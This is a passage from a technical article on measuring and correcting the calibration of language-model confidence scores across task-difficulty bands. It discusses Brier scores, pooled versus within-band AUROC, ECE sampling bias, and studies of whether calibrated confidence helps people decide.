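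Another method merges groups that behave alike. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) compared separate conformal thresholds for 24 groups with thresholds shared by clusters of such groups. The separate thresholds were close to the target on average but varied widely between runs, while the shared ones were slightly off target but much more stable. Sharing thresholds also weakens the guarantee, which falls short of the target by an amount that depends on how much a group differs from the rest of its cluster.

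Using difficulty as a second input also pools data, since every marked answer helps to fit the same three or four parameters. But easy questions can dominate the fit when they are plentiful. If the assumed shape is wrong, the error will probably be largest in the hard bands, which have little data to correct it.

### What an adaptive method needs

The difficulty estimate has to use information that the confidence score doesn't contain, such as the model's past results on similar tasks. If the estimate d depends only on the confidence score s, then the map g(s, d(s)) is also a function of s alone, and it has the same limits as a single map for all difficulties. The same is nearly true when both s and d come from agreement among the same ten answers.

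The correction needs marked answers at every level of difficulty. These have to come from the current version of the model, working on the kind of tasks it will face, since an update can make old marks misleading.

The correction also needs a score that is informative within each difficulty level. On MathQA, where it lacked one, every group-based or simple correction in the Detommaso study except the standard algorithm had a Brier score of 0.173. A constant score of 0.22 would have done equally well if the model had been right 22% of the time, which fits the paper's other figures. The corrected scores reflected the high overall error rate but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

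Fedorova and colleagues show that a correction can make confidence estimates worse on tasks harder than those it was fitted on. Binning fitted on MMLU, where Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time, worsened the model's Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.464. Topic and reasoning groups fitted on MMLU improved the score to 0.259, but a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on PopQA did better, at 0.166.

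Conformal prediction's guarantees also stop holding when conditions change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when models answered the same questions under pressure from a unanimous wrong answer.

A cautious rule is to treat the accuracy in the hardest marked band as a ceiling. If that accuracy is 40%, any task that appears harder gets a confidence of at most 0.40, and the system sends such tasks to a person until there are enough marked answers to form a new band. This assumes that accuracy keeps falling as difficulty rises, and that the difficulty estimate is high for unusually hard tasks. A hard task that looks easy would get the easy band's confidence of 0.95 without being sent to a person.

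## Testing calibration at each level of difficulty

A correction that adjusts for difficulty should be tested separately in each difficulty band, because calibration errors on easy and hard tasks can cancel out in a pooled score. But each band then has fewer answers, and careless sorting can make calibration errors appear where there are none.

### A test in five steps

1. Sort the test questions into bands by the model's failure rate on separate attempts, whose answers the test won't score.
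2. Fit the correction on other questions, leaving out the hardest band entirely.
3. Collect new answers to the test questions, and report overconfidence for each band with its sign.
4. Report the Brier score for each band, and compare it with the Brier score of a constant equal to the band's accuracy.
5. Report the same figures for the hardest band, which the correction has never seen.

The difficulty bands have to come from measured failure rates, not from the difficulty estimate that the correction uses. In the earlier example, where 80% of the difficulty labels were right, the scores were perfectly calibrated within each labeled band but off by 17.6 points within each true band. A test that used those labels would have shown no error.

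*It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows that assigning each answer to a difficulty band by the success rate of the other attempts at the same question also fails. Suppose a model gets five of ten attempts right. The other nine attempts have a success rate of 4/9 for each correct answer and 5/9 for each incorrect one. If the boundary between bands is 0.5, all the correct answers go into the hard band and all the incorrect ones into the easy band.

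Separate attempts avoid this, but measuring a failure rate precisely takes many of them. Under the usual approximation, which *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to this problem, the margin of error for a question with a true failure rate of 50% is 22 percentage points with 20 attempts and 10 with 100. Sorting questions into a few wide difficulty bands is therefore more reliable than using many narrow ones.

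Signed overconfidence shows the direction of an error, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues report it beside the Brier score. But errors at high and low scores can still cancel within a band, and the comparison with a constant helps to catch this. If a band has accuracy A, a constant score of A has a Brier score of A(1 − A). For any other score,

Brier = A(1 − A) + Σ_c w_c (c − A_c)² − Σ_c w_c (A_c − A)²

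Here w_c is the share of the band's answers with score c, and A_c is their accuracy. The first sum is the calibration error, and the second measures how well the score separates answers that are likely to be right from the rest. A score beats the constant only if the second sum is larger than the first.

Suppose half of the answers in a hard band get a confidence of 0.6 and are right 55% of the time, and the other half get 0.3 and are right 25% of the time. The band's accuracy is 0.40, so assigning 0.40 to every answer gives a Brier score of 0.24. The model's confidences give 0.24 + 0.0025 − 0.0225 = 0.22, which is slightly better. If the two confidences were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, they would rank the answers the same way, but the Brier score would be 0.34.

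The held-out band tests how well a correction works on tasks harder than any in the fitting data. Suppose a model gives every answer a raw score of 0.8 and has accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 in three bands. The table shows the scores that three corrections return in the third band after being fitted on equal numbers of answers from the first two.

| Correction | Score in the hardest band | Overconfidence |
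|---|---|---|
| One map for all tasks | 0.825 | 42.5 points |
| Accuracy of the hardest marked band as a ceiling | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Platt scaling with difficulty as a second input | 0.22 | −18 points |

The last correction assumes that each step in difficulty lowers the logit by the same amount. It fits the first two bands perfectly, so only the results on the held-out band show that the assumption is wrong.

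### How pooled AUROC misleads

A model that assigns a confidence of 0.95 to its answer on every easy question and 0.40 on every hard one is calibrated in both bands if it answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly. With 100 questions in each band, it gives 135 correct and 65 incorrect answers, which form 8,775 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Pairs | Which scores higher |
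|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 5,700 | The correct answer |
| Hard | Easy | 200 | The incorrect answer |
| Easy | Easy | 475 | Tie |
| Hard | Hard | 2,400 | Tie |

The pooled AUROC is (5,700 + 2,875/2) / 8,775 = 0.81, although the AUROC within each band is 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* gives the general formula for attempts grouped by problem, and it works for bands too:

pooled AUROC = λ · within-band AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-band AUROC

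where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same band. Here λ is 0.33 and the between-band AUROC is 0.97. If every group is a single question and the model answers it only once, λ is zero, so the pooled AUROC can't show whether the score distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

The paper also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct. It scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This score ignores the answer's text, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873. The paper then tested a probe that read a smaller model's hidden state after only four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled but 0.496 within problems.

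The company that accepts answers above 0.6 can still use a score that reflects only difficulty to decide which questions go to a person. It can also use the score to predict its error rate on a new mix of questions, if accuracy in each band stays the same. But it can't use the score to find the 40 correct answers among the hard ones or the five mistakes among the easy ones. If a person has time to check only ten easy answers, choosing them by score will catch half a mistake on average, the same as choosing them at random.

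Such a score also cannot choose the best of several answers to one question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four scores based on token probabilities on five reasoning models. Averaged over two mathematics tests and one science test, all 20 combinations of model and score ranked questions by difficulty better than they ranked answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at ranking answers.

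The researchers used token probabilities near the start of an answer, which reflect difficulty, to decide how many answers to generate, and those near the end to decide how much weight each answer got in a vote. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain majority vote among 256 answers, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. The reduction in tokens came from using the early probabilities, while the benefit of weighting the votes depended on the model.

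### Sampling error

ECE is almost never zero in practice, even when scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose answers with a score of 0.5 are correct half of the time in the long run, and a bin holds ten of them. The number of correct answers will differ from five by 1.23 on average, so the expected gap between the bin's accuracy and its score is about 0.12. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and adding more bins of ten leaves the expected ECE at about 0.12.

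For larger bins, the expected gap between a perfectly calibrated score p and the measured accuracy is about 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of answers in the bin.

| Answers per bin | Expected ECE near 50% | Expected ECE near 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

Sampling error alone can therefore make calibration look about twice as bad in a band with 50% accuracy as in one with 95%. Anyone who compares ECE across bands without correcting for this may find a difficulty effect that doesn't exist.

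The error can also lead researchers to choose the wrong correction. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers. The usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, favored the same method as the paper's best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. A version that uses as many equally filled bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin favored the same method as that estimate for seven. This version assumes that higher scores mean higher accuracy, which can be false for agreement scores on questions where a model repeats its mistakes.

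Signed overconfidence doesn't have this bias, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. This makes it a better main measure for small bands, if it is reported with a confidence interval. If the model answers each question several times, the interval should come from resampling whole questions, since answers to the same question are not independent.

Using fewer bins, with the same number of answers in each, reduces the sampling error in ECE. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the number of bins from the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. Each bin then has about 90 answers, so perfectly calibrated confidence scores near 50% would still have an expected ECE of about 0.04.

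Too few bins hide real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found that a recalibrated image classifier had a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins. The test used 25,000 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. If a model states only a few different confidence values, each value can have its own bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's stated values were close to the top of the scale.

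A debiased estimate subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. For squared errors, the corrected value for a bin with n answers, mean score c and observed accuracy A is

(c − A)² − A(1 − A)/(n − 1)

If seven of ten answers with a score of 0.5 are correct, the squared gap is 0.04 and the corrected value is 0.017. If six are correct, the corrected value is −0.017. Some corrected values must be negative for the average to be zero when the score is perfectly calibrated. But the true error can't be negative, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a method for constructing intervals that account for this.

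AUROC within a band compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is unreliable when there are few of either. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports AUROC only for models with at least five of each. GPT-6 Luna missed that minimum on one set of medical questions, with only four errors in each of two languages. Even five of each is very few. With samples that small, a score unrelated to correctness would often have an AUROC anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87. With 100 of each, the range narrows to 0.42 to 0.58.

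Marking errors also affect the measured AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) breaks it down by whether each mark is right. If one in ten "correct" marks and one in ten "incorrect" marks are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If the marker and the score are both biased toward long answers, the measured AUROC can be too high instead.

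### Wording, long answers and arithmetic

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence stays the same when only the wording changes. They applied ten methods of estimating confidence to 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four factual datasets. Their robustness score is one minus the typical variation in confidence when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning. Stability is the same measure for differently worded answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

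The table shows averages over the models on PopQA for five of the methods.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before the answer | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

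The probe that reads only the question has the lowest ECE of the five, although it gives every answer to a question the same score. Its AUROC is close to what difficulty alone can produce. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a score equal to each question's success rate had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

Low sensitivity can be appropriate, since a model's answers to a question may all be wrong in different ways and should then all score near zero. Sensitivity also doesn't depend on direction, so it can be high for a score that gives wrong answers more confidence than right ones. The three measures can therefore help detect a score that doesn't depend on the answer, but they can't replace a test on answers marked right or wrong.

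Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, collected 685,000 reasoned answers from 12 models to questions in science and mathematics. They took 250 questions from each test and sampled ten answers to each prompt. Of the four methods tested, only measuring the share of the ten answers that agreed gave well-calibrated confidence, even on GPQA. Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near certainty and mostly had no clear relation to correctness. The fourth method multiplied together the confidence values of all the tokens, so long answers got scores near zero.

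The result for agreement on the multiple-choice tests doesn't show that agreement works equally well for open questions of the same difficulty. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong. These yes-or-no judgments are much easier to compare than paragraphs, and with four options, a model that rejects every one is right 75% of the time. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the near-chance AUROC that Hayes and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on hard questions.

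In a separate experiment with the probabilities of the option letters, ECE was higher on GPQA and multiple-choice arithmetic than on MMLU. The researchers also show two calibration plots in which the score with no meaningful relation to correctness has the lower ECE. They recommend reading ECE alongside calibration plots and other measures.

Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, proposes a test closer to how people use confidence. A Llama model does simple arithmetic of rising difficulty and answers "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Moros-Daval repeats this with thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and charts the shares of correct, incorrect and declined answers at each difficulty. The aim is to find a "safe operating area", a range of difficulty in which the model either answers correctly or declines.

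This range doesn't always start with the easiest tasks. Earlier work by Moros-Daval and others found that GPT-4 made mistakes on easy problems while solving harder ones, and almost never declined to answer. The two-page abstract presents the new results only as charts, without error rates, so it is better evidence for the design than for any particular threshold. If confidence were calibrated within each band, an 80% threshold would mean that no more than a fifth of the accepted answers in any band would be wrong in the long run.

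### Whether better numbers help people

A score can pass all these tests and still not help anyone make better decisions. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers on 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty and found that few had tested the methods with people. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two papers used, 15 were multiple-choice. Only two combined a real use, realistic questions and tasks that people find hard, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. Only 10 of the 19 papers on methods trained on marked answers tested them on data unlike the training data.

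Their more fundamental objection is that calibration may be the wrong goal. They cite an experiment by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice, and a proof that calibrated confidence isn't always the best input for a person who also has their own judgment. They propose comparing people who get no advice, advice alone, or advice with a measure of uncertainty.

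Devic and colleagues argue that a field can spend years improving the wrong measure, and that tools that fail in use can cost more than studies with people would have. They are responding to the objection that simple benchmarks are a necessary first step and that such studies are too slow and expensive. Their example is a hospital system for detecting sepsis that performed poorly in practice and lost the trust of doctors and nurses.

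There is still a good case for keeping metrics such as ECE and the Brier score. Many systems decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, and no person interprets the score. Devic and colleagues accept that the metrics may be useful there. When people do see the score, the best way to display it may differ between doctors and programmers, and a developer can adapt a calibrated score for each group. The experiments Devic and colleagues cite are a reason to test the display as well, preferably on easy and hard tasks separately, since people may need the advice most where their own judgment is weakest.

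### When nobody can mark the answers

Some answers, such as forecasts and software repairs, can't be graded until their outcomes are known. Developers can record the confidence score and difficulty band in advance, then calculate the same measures when the outcomes arrive. By then they may have replaced the model, and the outcomes that arrive quickly may come from easier tasks.

Outcomes may also be missing for the answers that matter most. If a company acts only on answers with confidence above 0.6, it never learns how many of the others were right. It could estimate this by acting on or marking a small random sample of the rejected answers in each band.

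Repeated answers to the same question can reveal some overconfidence even if no one has graded them. If a question has only one correct answer, only one group of answers with the same meaning can be right. If the largest group contains 55% of the answers on average across a band of hard questions, the model's accuracy there can't be above 55%, so a mean confidence of 80% is at least 25 points too high. This method requires correct grouping and gives only an upper limit on accuracy.

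When all the answers agree, the limit is 100% and therefore useless. The wording tests of Xia and colleagues don't solve this problem, because a model can repeat a mistake with the same high confidence under every wording. For tasks that nobody can mark and whose outcomes never become known, the closest available evidence is the result on the held-out band, though the real tasks may be harder than those in the band.
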